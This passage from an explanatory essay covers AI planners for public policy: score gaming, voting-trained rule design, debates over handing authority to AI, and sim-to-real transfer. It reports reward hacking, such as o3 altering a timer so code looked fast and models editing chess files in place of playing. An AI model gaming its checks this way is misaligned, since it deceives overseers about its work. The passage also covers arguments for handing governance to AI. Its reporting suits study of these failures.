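| 60 | 60 | 24 |
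| 80 | 80 | 16 |

A weak planner that can only get people from 20 hours to 40 improves both the council's score and its residents' lives. A stronger planner that gets them to 80 hours doubles the score again but leaves residents only as well off as they were at 20. The council can't see the problem from the score, which rises the whole way. The score was a good guide within the range of outcomes people were used to, but strong optimizers are good at finding outcomes outside it.

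For example, in 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners using the game's own points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The developers assumed that points would reflect how well the boat raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

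Later and far more capable systems have done similar things. In June 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported that when OpenAI's o3 model was scored on making a program run faster, it instead changed the timer so that the program always appeared fast. METR found behaviour of this kind in about 30% of o3's attempts at a set of AI research tasks, where the model could read the code that scored it, and in under 1% of attempts at a broader set of tasks. When METR asked the model whether the timer trick was what the user wanted, it answered no every time, so it was not simply confused about the goal.

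Also in 2025, Palisade Research told language models to beat a strong chess program, and some of them edited the file that recorded the position of the pieces instead of playing better moves. The rules of chess were fixed, but the models could also edit the game's files.

People exploit scores too. When English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, newspapers reported that some patients were waiting outside in ambulances, where the clock had not started. A planner scored on official statistics could likewise improve people's lives or just the statistics, and the second is often easier.

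Developers can fix a score when they notice a problem, as OpenAI could have done by giving points only for finishing the race. That works in a game because everyone can see that the boat is on fire. In a tax system, the first people to notice a problem are often the ones it harms, so they need some way to get the score changed.

### Training an AI to win votes

One response is to make people's approval the score. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to design a rule for sharing money that people would vote for.

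The planner worked on an investment game for four players. In every round, one player receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, from 2 to 10. Chance decides who gets the 10 coins. Each player secretly puts some coins into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. If the rule divides it equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 coins from it, so each player does better by keeping their coins while the others contribute. But if nobody contributes, nobody gains anything.

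The researchers started with three standard rules. *Strict egalitarian* splits the fund equally. *Libertarian* pays each player 1.6 times what they put in. *Liberal egalitarian* pays people according to the share of their coins that they put in, on the principle that people are responsible for their choices but not for how much they started with. Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins, two poorer players put in both of their 2 coins, and the last puts in 1 of 2. The fund grows from 10 coins to 16:

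| Player | Puts in | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer player | 5 of 10 | 4 | 8 | 2.67 |
| Two poorer players, each | 2 of 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 5.33 |
| Last poorer player | 1 of 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.67 |

An experiment with 756 people showed a weakness in each of the three rules. Under equal sharing, contributions fell as the game went on. The libertarian rule encouraged the richer player to contribute more, but left the players very unequal. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat, and were lower when the other players were poorer. In the example, the richer player puts in 5 coins under this rule and gets back 2.67.

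Training a planner directly on people would have been too slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people, using records of earlier games. Each of these virtual players predicted how many coins a person would put in next. The researchers had found that people's votes depended mostly on their payouts relative to their starting coins, so the virtual players voted on that basis. A virtual player whose relative payouts totaled 1 more under rule A than under rule B would vote for A about 80% of the time.

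The planner then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won as many of these votes as possible against a rival rule. The researchers tested this rule on real people, used the new data to improve the virtual players, and trained the planner again.

To choose the rival, the researchers created a family of rules by mixing the standard ones in different proportions, then ran elections between them among the virtual players. They picked the liberal egalitarian rule because no other rule in the family could beat it. The rules could have formed a cycle like the one over the town's school, but there was no cycle at the top.

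The rule the planner learned is close to liberal egalitarian. It pays people mainly according to the share of their coins they put in, which helps players who started with little. Unlike the liberal egalitarian rule, it returns almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins, so rich players have to contribute a lot to get much back.

To test the rule, new groups of people played ten rounds under it and ten under a rival, in random order, and then voted on which they wanted for a final paid round. The chance of each rule being used was equal to its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The learned rule won every comparison:

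| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% of 776 |
| Libertarian | 61% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% of 1,744 |
| Rule learned with perfectly rational virtual players | 57% of 736 |
| Human referees | 62% of 244 |

The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour on virtual players and earned £2 for every vote they won. They were more reluctant than the AI to give the richer player a low payout, and they did not reward poor players enough for putting in most of what they had.

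The learned rule beat the liberal egalitarian rule by only a small margin. In the most unequal version of the game, where the poorer players started with 2 coins, the learned rule got 47% of the votes, too close to half to tell which rule players preferred. The liberal egalitarian rule, a well-known principle from philosophy, did about as well there as a rule that took thousands of people's games to train.

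The comparison with rational virtual players matters for the AI Economist, whose workers also learned to maximize their own scores. In unequal games, the planner trained with rational players paid mostly the three poorer players and neglected the richer one. When real people played, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less, including the poor majority that the rule was meant to please. When all players started with the same amount, the two learned rules were equally popular. Models of rational people may therefore be good enough when people start as equals, but much worse when they start with unequal amounts.

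### What a majority leaves unsettled

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at the expense of a minority, and suggest building protections for minorities into the score, like those in constitutions. In their game, the rich player already had some protection, because any rule that treated that player badly lost the contributions that made the fund worth sharing. A minority with nothing to withhold, such as disabled people who can't work, would have no such protection from a planner scored only on votes.

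A vote also doesn't show how strongly people prefer one option. The learned rule beat the liberal egalitarian one with 54.5% of the votes, and the result would have been the same if the other 45.5% had hated the learned rule.

Unlike most voters, the players tried both rules before choosing and knew that luck alone had made one of them richer. Many rich taxpayers believe they earned their money, and many of their neighbours disagree. Voters who disagree about this might not choose the same rule as the players. The players also didn't know whether a person or an AI had set the rule, and Koster and colleagues think the players might have preferred a human if they had known.

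The planner was also still maximizing a formula, in this case a model of how people vote, and it could exploit any errors in that model. Going back to real people after each stage of training is a good defence, but a government could do this only as often as it could hold a vote.

Another approach is to collect people's opinions instead of their votes on ready-made rules. In 2024 researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere described the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the group might agree on, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to pick a winning statement, the members criticize it, and the language model revises it. Participants preferred the AI's statements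 to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

Arrow's theorem applies to the ranking step as it does to any other. But the system can write a new statement, whereas Ana, Ben and Chloe could only choose from three plans. Sometimes a fourth plan suits everyone better. When no such plan exists, a statement that everyone accepts may just be vague, and a council can't set a tax rate from it.

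### Handing over the decision

The planner in Democratic AI designed a rule, and people decided whether to keep it. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government", in which AI systems make policy without people, and want elected representatives to remain in charge of carrying out policies. In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public over whether elected representatives should always have that role.

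Much of the dispute was about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), some of its employees believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. They argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. By the same reasoning, if an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational, or even unethical.

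This is a serious argument. Around 40,000 people die on American roads every year. If AI drivers halved that number, a country that kept human drivers on principle would be accepting about 20,000 avoidable deaths a year. People who insist on human control have to explain what it is worth and who would be harmed by keeping it.

The argument is strongest where people already agree on the score. Almost everyone wants fewer road deaths, so people can largely agree on what it means for an AI to drive better than a person. To say that an AI governs better, someone first has to choose between scores such as total income and the income of the worst-off. Even when people share a goal, they still have to weigh it against others. Nobody wanted more pandemic deaths, but the best federal payments in the pandemic simulator still depended heavily on the weight given to health relative to the economy.

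Rival executives objected on different grounds. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said that losing all control over the future in exchange for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). On this view, having a say in how society works is valuable in itself, and good results don't make up for losing it.

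Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed. He called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that people should not trade "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. A dictator might decide faster than a parliament, but that would not justify giving up self-government.

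*Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks handing government to AI is "a terrible idea". He distinguishes this from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a piece of software from start to finish, where his view is mixed. He expects automation to save many lives, but he would accept limits on some uses, for example to give people time to adapt to losing their jobs, or to stop AI from building its own successors without enough supervision. He also accused other AI leaders of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

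An AI that completes a task works towards a goal that someone else has set and can change, while an AI that governs would set the goal itself. This distinction is useful, but some jobs are hard to classify. "Find the tax schedule that raises $100 million with the least loss of income" sounds like a task, but the schedule that does this might take most of the money from people who can't easily move or work less. A council that accepts it has also accepted a view of who should pay.

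Some of Amodei's earlier remarks describe AI choosing the score, or come close to it. Mills recalls a 2024 essay in which Amodei described one possible future economy where AI systems hand out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. The AI would then be choosing the score, although Amodei added that its judgement could derive from human values. He has also said that people will often want to keep control, even where they decide worse than an AI would. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Anthropic says that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

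Many people who expect a handover don't want one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a big AI company who saw no other option once superintelligence exists, and thought being ruled by a benevolent AI was at least better than everyone dying. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opposes a handover but finds the alternatives worse or unstable, apart from not building superintelligent AI. The worry is that if a company or country that lets AI make its decisions outperforms those that don't, the others may have to follow or lose, whatever their citizens would prefer.

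Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" and rejects it. In a lecture at Harvard, he argued that its supporters have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people. He said that someone told five or ten years ago what today's systems can do would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he also admitted he could be wrong. He thinks many basic principles of liberalism may have to go if companies run entirely by AI start to beat those run by people. Slow displacement so far is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about systems that don't exist yet.

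People could also lose control without anybody deciding to hand it over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human work and thinking, it can weaken the ways people control large systems, including voting and consumer choice. The rich player in the investment game could protect themselves only because the others needed their coins. Similarly, a government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to listen to them, and it would have less of one if AI systems did the work. This could happen even if each step were a task in Amodei's sense, with a person choosing the goal.

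Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes giving the public a more direct say by having a citizens' assembly decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The assembly would represent the world's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Its members would not be selling products or running for election, which is an advantage over everyone who took part in the November dispute. They would still need a way to make companies and governments follow their decisions.

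## Transfer: when good results in a simulator carry over

Suppose the town's residents agree on a score, and the council uses a simulator to find the tax that does best on it. The tax still has to work in the real town. A policy *transfers* if it also does well in the real setting it was meant for. The *sim-to-real gap* measures how far it falls short:

gap = V(best real policy) − V(policy chosen in the simulator)

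V is the score a policy earns in the real world, so both terms are real-world scores. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses the same definition for costs, with the two terms swapped.

Suppose the council's simulator uses an elasticity of 0.25, which gives a best rate of 80%, but the residents' true elasticity is 1. Real revenue is then t(1 − t). The town raises 0.16, although a rate of 50% would have raised 0.25, so the gap is 0.09, or 36% of what was possible. The council can't observe this gap, because it doesn't know what other rates would have raised. It sees only that revenue was 0.16 after a forecast of 0.535.

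### What a wrong simulator can still get right

| Tax rate | Revenue in the simulator (e = 0.25) | Real revenue (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.189 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.352 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.420 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.477 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.535 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The simulator gets the revenue from nearly every tax rate wrong, overstating it by 18% at a rate of 20% and by more than a factor of three at 80%. But it ranks the rates up to 50% correctly. If national law capped the town's tax at 50%, the council would choose 50%, which really is the best rate, and the gap would be zero even though the revenue forecast was 68% too high. The simulator also correctly shows that a 100% tax is hopeless, as would almost any simulator in which people respond to taxes.

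A minister needs the value to write a budget, but only the ranking to choose between two taxes. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) gives an example of how much easier the ranking can be. AI agents searched for theories of human behaviour by running experiments on Centaur, a language model trained on psychology data. Centaur differs from real people in places, yet the resulting theories predicted new human data better than the standard theories the search began with. Centaur only had to be right where the competing theories disagreed. The paper suggests moving to human participants once the theories' predictions become similar, or once the experiments stray from what Centaur was trained on. By the same reasoning, a rough simulator could help the town choose between 5% and 50%, but probably not between 45% and 50%.

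Roboticists measure this with the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient, which compares how well several strategies do in the simulator with how well they do in reality. *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots* (2021) credits the measure to Kadian and colleagues. For the town's tax rates of 20%, 40% and 50%, the correlation is 0.98, but it drops to 0.22 when 60% and 80% are included. A council that had only tried taxes of up to 50% would find the simulator excellent at ranking them, and would have no warning that it could be wrong about 80%.

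*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a stricter test for laboratory robots, in which researchers check a simulator's ranking against real runs that were not used to build it. For taxes, the equivalent of those runs would be past reforms, and most countries have few that are comparable.

A simulator also tends to overestimate its top-ranked policy the most. If 100 tax schedules would all do equally well in reality, and a simulator's forecasts are randomly off by about 4%, the schedule that ranks first will look about 10% better than it is, because the search picks the one with the most favorable error. Some of the 8.9% gain in GDP that Mi and colleagues found in their economic model may come from such errors.

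A failed transfer can show what is wrong with a simulator. In *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026), researchers built models of fish behaviour from recordings, trained a robot's strategy on the models, and then tested it on live fish. The real fish varied much more from one trial to the next than the simulated fish and took longer to reach the goal. They also gradually became less engaged, which the simulated fish did not. The researchers use the size of the gap between simulated and live results to judge each model. Language models used as simulated survey respondents also vary too little.

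### How small errors add up over time

So far the town's tax has had no lasting effects, so a mistake in one year does no harm in the next. A school reform or a pension rule does have lasting effects. If the simulator is slightly wrong about what happens this year, it starts next year from the wrong place, and the errors can build up.

The *simulation lemma*, a basic result in reinforcement learning, limits how far they can build up. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state its assumptions. The simulator and the real world must have the same possible states and actions. The score at each step lies between 0 and 1, and later scores count for less by a factor of γ per step. In every state, the simulator's probabilities for the next state may differ from the true ones by at most ε, which is the sum of all the absolute differences. If the simulator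 also scores every step correctly, then for any policy:

|V in the simulator − V in reality| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

Errors in the score itself add a further term.

A simulator with an ε of 0.02 is very accurate. For example, it might put the chance of a recession at 10% when the true chance is 11%. Its probabilities of a recession and of no recession are then each off by 0.01, which adds up to 0.02.

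The usual proof adds up the damage from every step. At each step, the simulator sends at most 1% of the probability to the wrong states. Being in a wrong state can lower the score by at most the whole future score, which is 1/(1 − γ). The discount weights of all the steps also add up to 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying these three numbers, with one more γ because the damage starts a step later, gives the formula.

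| Discount γ | Highest possible total score | Limit on the error, usual formula | Limit on the error, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the simulator's forecast is a useful guide, but at 0.99 the usual formula allows an error of 99 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr show that the usual proof is too pessimistic because it counts the same probability as diverging more than once. They track how much of the simulated future still agrees with the real one, which is at least 99% after one step, 0.99² after two, and about half after 69. Assuming the worst about the rest gives the limits in the last column, and they prove that no smaller limit always holds.

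The proof uses a pair of tiny worlds, which can be described as a simulated and a real version of a town with one big employer. The town scores 1 each year the employer stays and 0 every year after it leaves. In the simulator the employer never leaves, but in reality there is a 1% chance each year that it does. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, the town's future has a value of 100 in the simulator but 50.3 in reality, even though the simulator's forecast for next year would be nearly perfect.

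The damage is this large because the town never recovers. If a departed employer had a 50% chance of being replaced each year, the real value would be 98, and the simulator's error would hardly matter. Long-run forecasts are therefore much safer for policies whose harm people can undo than for policies that, for example, drive an industry abroad.

The council mainly cares about how much worse its chosen policy is than the best one. The limit on that gap is twice the limit on the error for a single policy, because the simulator could overrate the policy it ranks first and underrate the best one, both by the full amount. Even with Lobel and Parr's improvement, the guarantee at a discount factor of 0.99 is that the town will lose no more than 99.5 points out of 100.

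A government could get a stronger guarantee by using a lower discount factor γ, but with γ at 0.9, a benefit 50 years away counts for only half a percent of the same benefit today. Judging a school reform by its effect on pupils' whole careers requires a γ close to 1, where the guarantee is weakest. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, in which the limit on the gap grows with the square of that number. Judging a policy over 40 years instead of 10 therefore makes the limit 16 times as large.

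These are worst cases, so a simulator can do far better than its guarantee. It can also do worse than the formula's bound if it breaks the formula's assumptions. For example, a simulator of payroll taxes that leaves out bonuses paid in gold bars lacks some of the real world's states and actions, so the lemma doesn't apply to it.

### Errors that experience never corrects

The lemma takes the simulator's errors as given, but a government would also want to know whether it can find them by observing what happens. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) examine this question in *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist*, using a programme that sends vans around a city to test people for HIV. A simulator fitted to two years of clinic data predicts how many new cases a van will find in each zone.

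One kind of error comes from how the programme collected its data. Suppose that a zone has an outbreak in half of all weeks, and that a van finds 10 cases in an outbreak week and 2 in a quiet one. Staff heard about most outbreaks, so they sent a van in 90% of outbreak weeks and 10% of quiet ones. The recorded visits average 9.2 cases, but a van that went every week would average 6. Collecting more records the same way only makes the 9.2 more precise, because staff still choose the weeks. If the programme sent vans in randomly chosen weeks, the average would be 6.

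Randomizing doesn't help when the simulator has the wrong form. For example, a simulator might assume that every extra van in a zone finds the same number of cases, when the second van really finds far fewer than the first. Better data would improve the estimate of that number, but no single number is right for every van, so someone would have to rewrite the simulator.

Parikh and colleagues then split the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The first comes from errors about situations that the current plan already reaches, and a planner who keeps updating the simulator with new results will eventually close it. The second comes from errors about situations the plan never reaches. *Passive learning*, which means updating only on results from the current plan, never closes this part. For example, if the simulator ranks a zone low because nobody has tested there, the planner sends no van there,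 and the ranking stays low.

Whether the town would recover from its 80% tax depends on how its simulator links what the council observes to what it doesn't. The council's formula has one unknown, e. In the first year, income is 0.2 instead of the expected 0.67, which shows that e is 1, so the council moves to 50%, a rate it had never tried. But if the council could also tax land, and an old survey in its simulator wrongly indicated that a land tax would raise almost nothing, the council would tax only income. Income tax receipts contain no information about land, so the council could update its simulator every year for a century without finding the error.

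Parikh and colleagues illustrate the two parts of the gap with constructed examples, not real deployments. In a vending-machine business, the errors lie mostly in situations that the current plan reaches. Experimenting early costs money, but it beats passive learning if the business runs long enough to recover the cost. In the HIV example, a corridor separates a well-monitored region from a poorly monitored one, and vans reach the other side only through deliberate exploration.

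In a revised version of the study, they simulated 999 vending machines over 1,024 days, with customer demand changing after the simulator's calibration. A machine that sells out doesn't show how much more it could have sold, so a rise in demand can stay hidden. The researchers compared several ways of running the machines with simply trusting the simulator:

- **Demand rises out of sight across the fleet, and unsold stock is expensive.** Planned experiments typically earned 72% more than trusting the simulator, and passive learning 51% more.
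- **Unsold stock is cheap.** No method gained more than about 3%.
- **Demand hasn't changed, and unsold stock is expensive.** Planned experiments cost about 2%. Two methods that kept trying new orders on every machine lost 16–30% and 87–96%.

Passive learning did so well in the first case because its simulator was built with the correct sales for each order at low, middle and high demand. Passive learning only had to work out the mix of the three, much as the council only had to work out e. Few governments know the possible responses to an untried tax that precisely.

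The researchers also prove that experiments involve an unavoidable trade-off. A change that affects only untried options can't be noticed until somebody tries one, and each try does worse than the current policy if nothing has changed. A council that limits its losses from experiments therefore limits its chance of noticing such a change. If the untried option keeps improving, the loss from ignoring it grows quickly. An option that gains one point a year on the current policy would have earned 55 more points in total after 10 years, and 210 more after 20.

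### Training on many simulators

Robotics researchers often deal with uncertainty about the real world by training in many versions of a simulator, with different friction, weights or lighting. They call this *domain randomization*. The town could do the same by training on elasticities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and choosing the rate that raises the most on average. That rate is about 67%:

| True elasticity | Best possible revenue | Revenue at 80% | Revenue at 67% |
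|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.508 |
| 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.358 | 0.385 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.221 |
| 2 (not in training) | 0.148 | 0.032 | 0.073 |

This cuts the gap from 0.09 to 0.03 if the true elasticity is 1, but slightly lowers the town's revenue if 0.25 was right.

The method relies on the real world resembling one of the variants. At an elasticity of 2, which the council did not include, the town collects only half of what it could. Varying the elasticity also does not correct an error that all the variants share, such as leaving out residents' option to move to the next town.

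Hu and colleagues studied a worst-case version, similar to the training that made the AI Economist's planner more reliable with unfamiliar workers. It looks for the strategy whose largest gap across all the simulators is as small as possible. For the town, this also gives about 67%. They prove that the gap then grows only with the square root of the task's length, so a task four times as long has at most about twice the gap. In the simulation lemma, the gap grows with the square of the length. One reason for the improvement is that the strategy can use all its past observations to adjust to whichever simulator matches the real world. But the proof requires the real world to be one of the simulators, and it covers only systems that follow linear equations with random noise. The gap also grows with the complexity of the set of simulators, so adding every economy a council can think of can weaken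 the guarantee.

### Using the simulator to choose experiments

A simulator that is too inaccurate to choose a policy may still be accurate enough to train strategies for exploring the real world. Wagenmaker and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that had to push a puck. A strategy trained to solve the task in a simulator failed in all six real trials when transferred directly to the robot. They then used the simulator to train a varied set of exploration strategies, ran those on the real robot, and trained a final strategy on the data they collected. The final strategy solved the task in all six trials.

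Their explanation is that exploring takes less precision than succeeding. A robot with a poor model of friction will miss the target, but it will still hit the puck and see where it goes. A council with a poor estimate of the elasticity could likewise use its simulator to pick a few informative tax rates to try, then set the final rate based on the results.

The researchers prove that the approach can work where direct transfer fails, as long as the simulator's error is below a fixed threshold and some exploring strategy in the simulator can reach everything that matters. The number of real trials must also be practical. In their guarantee, this number grows with the 16th power of the task's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 65,536. The robot needed far fewer trials than that, but it could also start again after every attempt, whereas a town that has tried one tax can't return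 to the same starting conditions to try another.

The vending machine study by Parikh and colleagues is another reason for modest expectations. In the case where experiments helped most, tests that the simulator had ranked as most valuable did no better than randomly placed ones. The simulator was still useful for deciding whether to run a test at all and for estimating its cost in advance.

### Carrying a result to another population

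The results of an experiment also have to transfer from the people who took part to everyone else. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this is possible in their theory of *transportability*. The analyst draws a diagram of which factors influence which, and marks the ones that may differ between the two populations. Mathematical rules then show whether the experiment's results, combined with ordinary observations of the new population, are enough to calculate the effect there.

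In the simplest case, the two populations differ only in their mix of groups:

effect in the new place = Σ (effect on group z in the old place) × (share of group z in the new place)

Suppose a neighbouring town finds in an experiment that a tax rise cuts the reported income of employees by 1% and that of self-employed people by 6%. The self-employed earn a fifth of that town's income, so its total reported income falls by 2%. In a town where they earn half of all income, the same tax rise would cut the total by 3.5%, so a council there that relied on the 2% figure would expect too much revenue.

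The calculation assumes that self-employed people respond the same way in both towns. If the second town has more builders who take cash, the 6% is wrong there, and reweighting can't correct it. The council could split the self-employed into builders and others, provided the first town recorded who was a builder. If a relevant difference wasn't recorded, the rules may show that no formula works, and the council then needs to run its own experiment. Parikh and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't show which experiment to run.

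Anyone who applies a simulator fitted to one country's past to another country, or to a later decade, has to list what differs and argue that everything else is the same. That argument can be wrong, but critics can at least see what it assumes. The assumptions are hard to see when a planner has been trained on thousands of random variants of a simulator.

### Better than what?

People who favour using simulators can reply that all of this sets the standard too high. Governments don't choose perfect policies now. They rely on elasticities from other countries, forecasting models with known faults, and political compromise. On this view, the useful comparison is between the simulator's policy and the one a government would otherwise have:

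improvement = V(policy chosen in the simulator) − V(current policy)

A policy can be far from the best and still be worth adopting. In the town with a true elasticity of 1, the 80% tax raises 0.16. That is better than a 10% tax, which raises 0.09, but worse than a 40% tax, which raises 0.24. If the town now charges 20%, switching to 80% would leave revenue unchanged but cut residents' after-tax income from 0.64 to 0.04.

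There is also evidence that training a forecasting model on a flawed simulator can work better than training it on historical data. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, studied two occasions when a large retailer introduced a new rule for ordering stock, covering about 20,000 products in the first case and 100,000 in the second. The retailer needed to forecast how much stock would arrive at its warehouses, but all its data came from earlier rules. The researchers trained one model on that data and an identical one on simulations of the new rule. The simulator was off by about 12–13%, even when they gave it the actual demand. The model trained on it still had the smaller error in both cases, by 1.2–3.1 percentage points in the first and 12.5–18.7 in the second. Adjusting that model with early results from the new rule cut its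 error by up to 2.5 points more.

The researchers suspect that the simulator helped more in the second case because the new rule differed more from the old ones. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) found the same pattern with simulated users of HeartSteps, a mobile-health programme. Reusing past users' data works well when a new version of the programme resembles the last one, and the simulator is worth the effort when they differ. This is encouraging because governments most want help with policies unlike any they have tried.

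Taxes are a harder case. Wang and colleagues' simulator replays real customer demand and treats it as unaffected by how the retailer orders stock. That is reasonable for shoppers, who never see the ordering rule, but a tax simulator mainly has to predict how people respond to the tax rules. The study also tested forecasts only under a rule the retailer had already chosen, not whether a simulator could find a better one.

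Current policymaking also has strengths that the comparison can hide. Governments have a record of how an existing tax performed but only a forecast for a simulated one, and that forecast is too optimistic if the tax was chosen as the best of many candidates. They also tend to change taxes by a few points at a time, which limits the harm from a mistake. The simulator would have moved a town from a 20% tax straight to 80%, far outside the town's experience, where the simulator was least accurate.

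A fair comparison should therefore include a sensible council that uses the same simulator more cautiously, such as by taking small steps toward the recommended policy and stopping if revenue falls short of expectations. It should also include simple formulas, because a learned schedule can perform worse than they do, as the AI Economist's did with unfamiliar workers. A finance ministry that replaced a crude model with a sophisticated one could end up worse off without noticing, because both would look fine in the simulator.

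## Tests with real people, governments and businesses

A government can only find out whether a simulator's policy beats its current one by trying it on people. Researchers have rarely done this with a policy an AI system chose, but there are now enough related tests to compare, ranging from five-minute computer games to a year-long auction worth billions of dollars.

### The AI Economist's taxes on paid players

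For the 2020 version of *The AI Economist*, researchers hired Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to play the wood-and-stone game in groups of four. Players earned $5 plus a bonus that rose with their after-tax coins and fell with the labour they did. Average pay was $11.26 for about half an hour. Players went through four rounds in random order, one each with no tax, US federal rates, the Saez formula and a schedule the AI planner had learned.

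The researchers had to change the game before people could play it:

- **One fixed schedule.** In the simulation, the planner set new rates every tax year. The players faced a single schedule that the researchers had picked from several learned ones. It taxed middle incomes more heavily than the alternatives did.
- **No trade.** None of the trading screens that the researchers tried was easy enough to use.
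- **Different costs.** Walking and gathering became free, and building a house took 50% more labour.
- **Lower brackets.** People earned much less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided every income threshold by three. A bracket that had started at 39 coins now started at 13.

The first batch had 57 rounds and 58 players, and the second had 68 rounds and 57 players. The researchers left out 14 of the 125 rounds because the group had produced fewer than 1,000 coins. They attributed the low output mainly to bad connections and idle players.

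In the first batch, the learned schedule did about as well as the Saez formula and the US rates on equality times productivity, and clearly better than no tax. It had also done about as well as the Saez formula with simulated workers, so that result carried over to people. In the second batch, the learned schedule beat all three alternatives on income-weighted utility. The planner that reset its rates every year had beaten the formula by 16% in simulation, but the researchers did not test it on people.

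People also blocked others from reaching wood and stone and trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had never learned to do. The researchers think the lack of trade encouraged this, because a player who can't buy a rival's wood loses nothing by blocking that rival. The blocking made productivity vary widely from round to round.

The test shows that a tax schedule learned entirely from simulated workers can hold up with real people without retraining. This wasn't guaranteed, since some learned schedules later did badly with simulated workers slightly different from those in training. But the test doesn't show that an AI planner can adjust taxes as people respond, because the planner had no part in the game once it began. The researchers also needed to know roughly what people would earn before they could set the brackets.

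There are also statistical reasons for caution. Leaving out rounds with low output could make a tax that discourages work look better than it is, because its worst rounds would be excluded. In the first batch, the researchers also tested differences player by player, but all four players in a round share one score, so the 58 players provided less independent evidence than their number suggests.

### Managing a shared pool

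In a later experiment, the test differed much less from the simulation. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, used a game in which four players share a pool of 200 units. Each round, a manager hands out units from the pool, and each player chooses how many to return and keeps the rest as earnings. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool cannot hold more than 200. The game ends if the pool is empty.

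When the manager hands out the whole pool, the pool refills exactly if everyone returns 1/1.4, or 71%, of what they get. If everyone returns half, it shrinks by 30% a round and has about 6 units left after ten rounds.

The researchers first tried simple rules. Equal shares gave players no reason to return anything, and only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds. The proportional rule gave each player a share that matched what they had returned in the last round. A player who returned nothing once then received nothing, so they had nothing to return and could never rejoin. Under this rule 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still taking part.

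Koster and colleagues then trained neural networks to imitate the players in several hundred earlier games, much as they had for Democratic AI. They trained a planner on these virtual players to maximize total earnings. When new groups of real people played, those under the planner earned about 150% more than those under the proportional rule, the best of the simple rules. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini index of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under the proportional rule.

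The planner shared units fairly evenly when the pool was full and favoured generous players when it was low. It cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. The researchers wrote a simple rule that did something similar. It divides one part of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned:

part divided equally = (pool/200)^22

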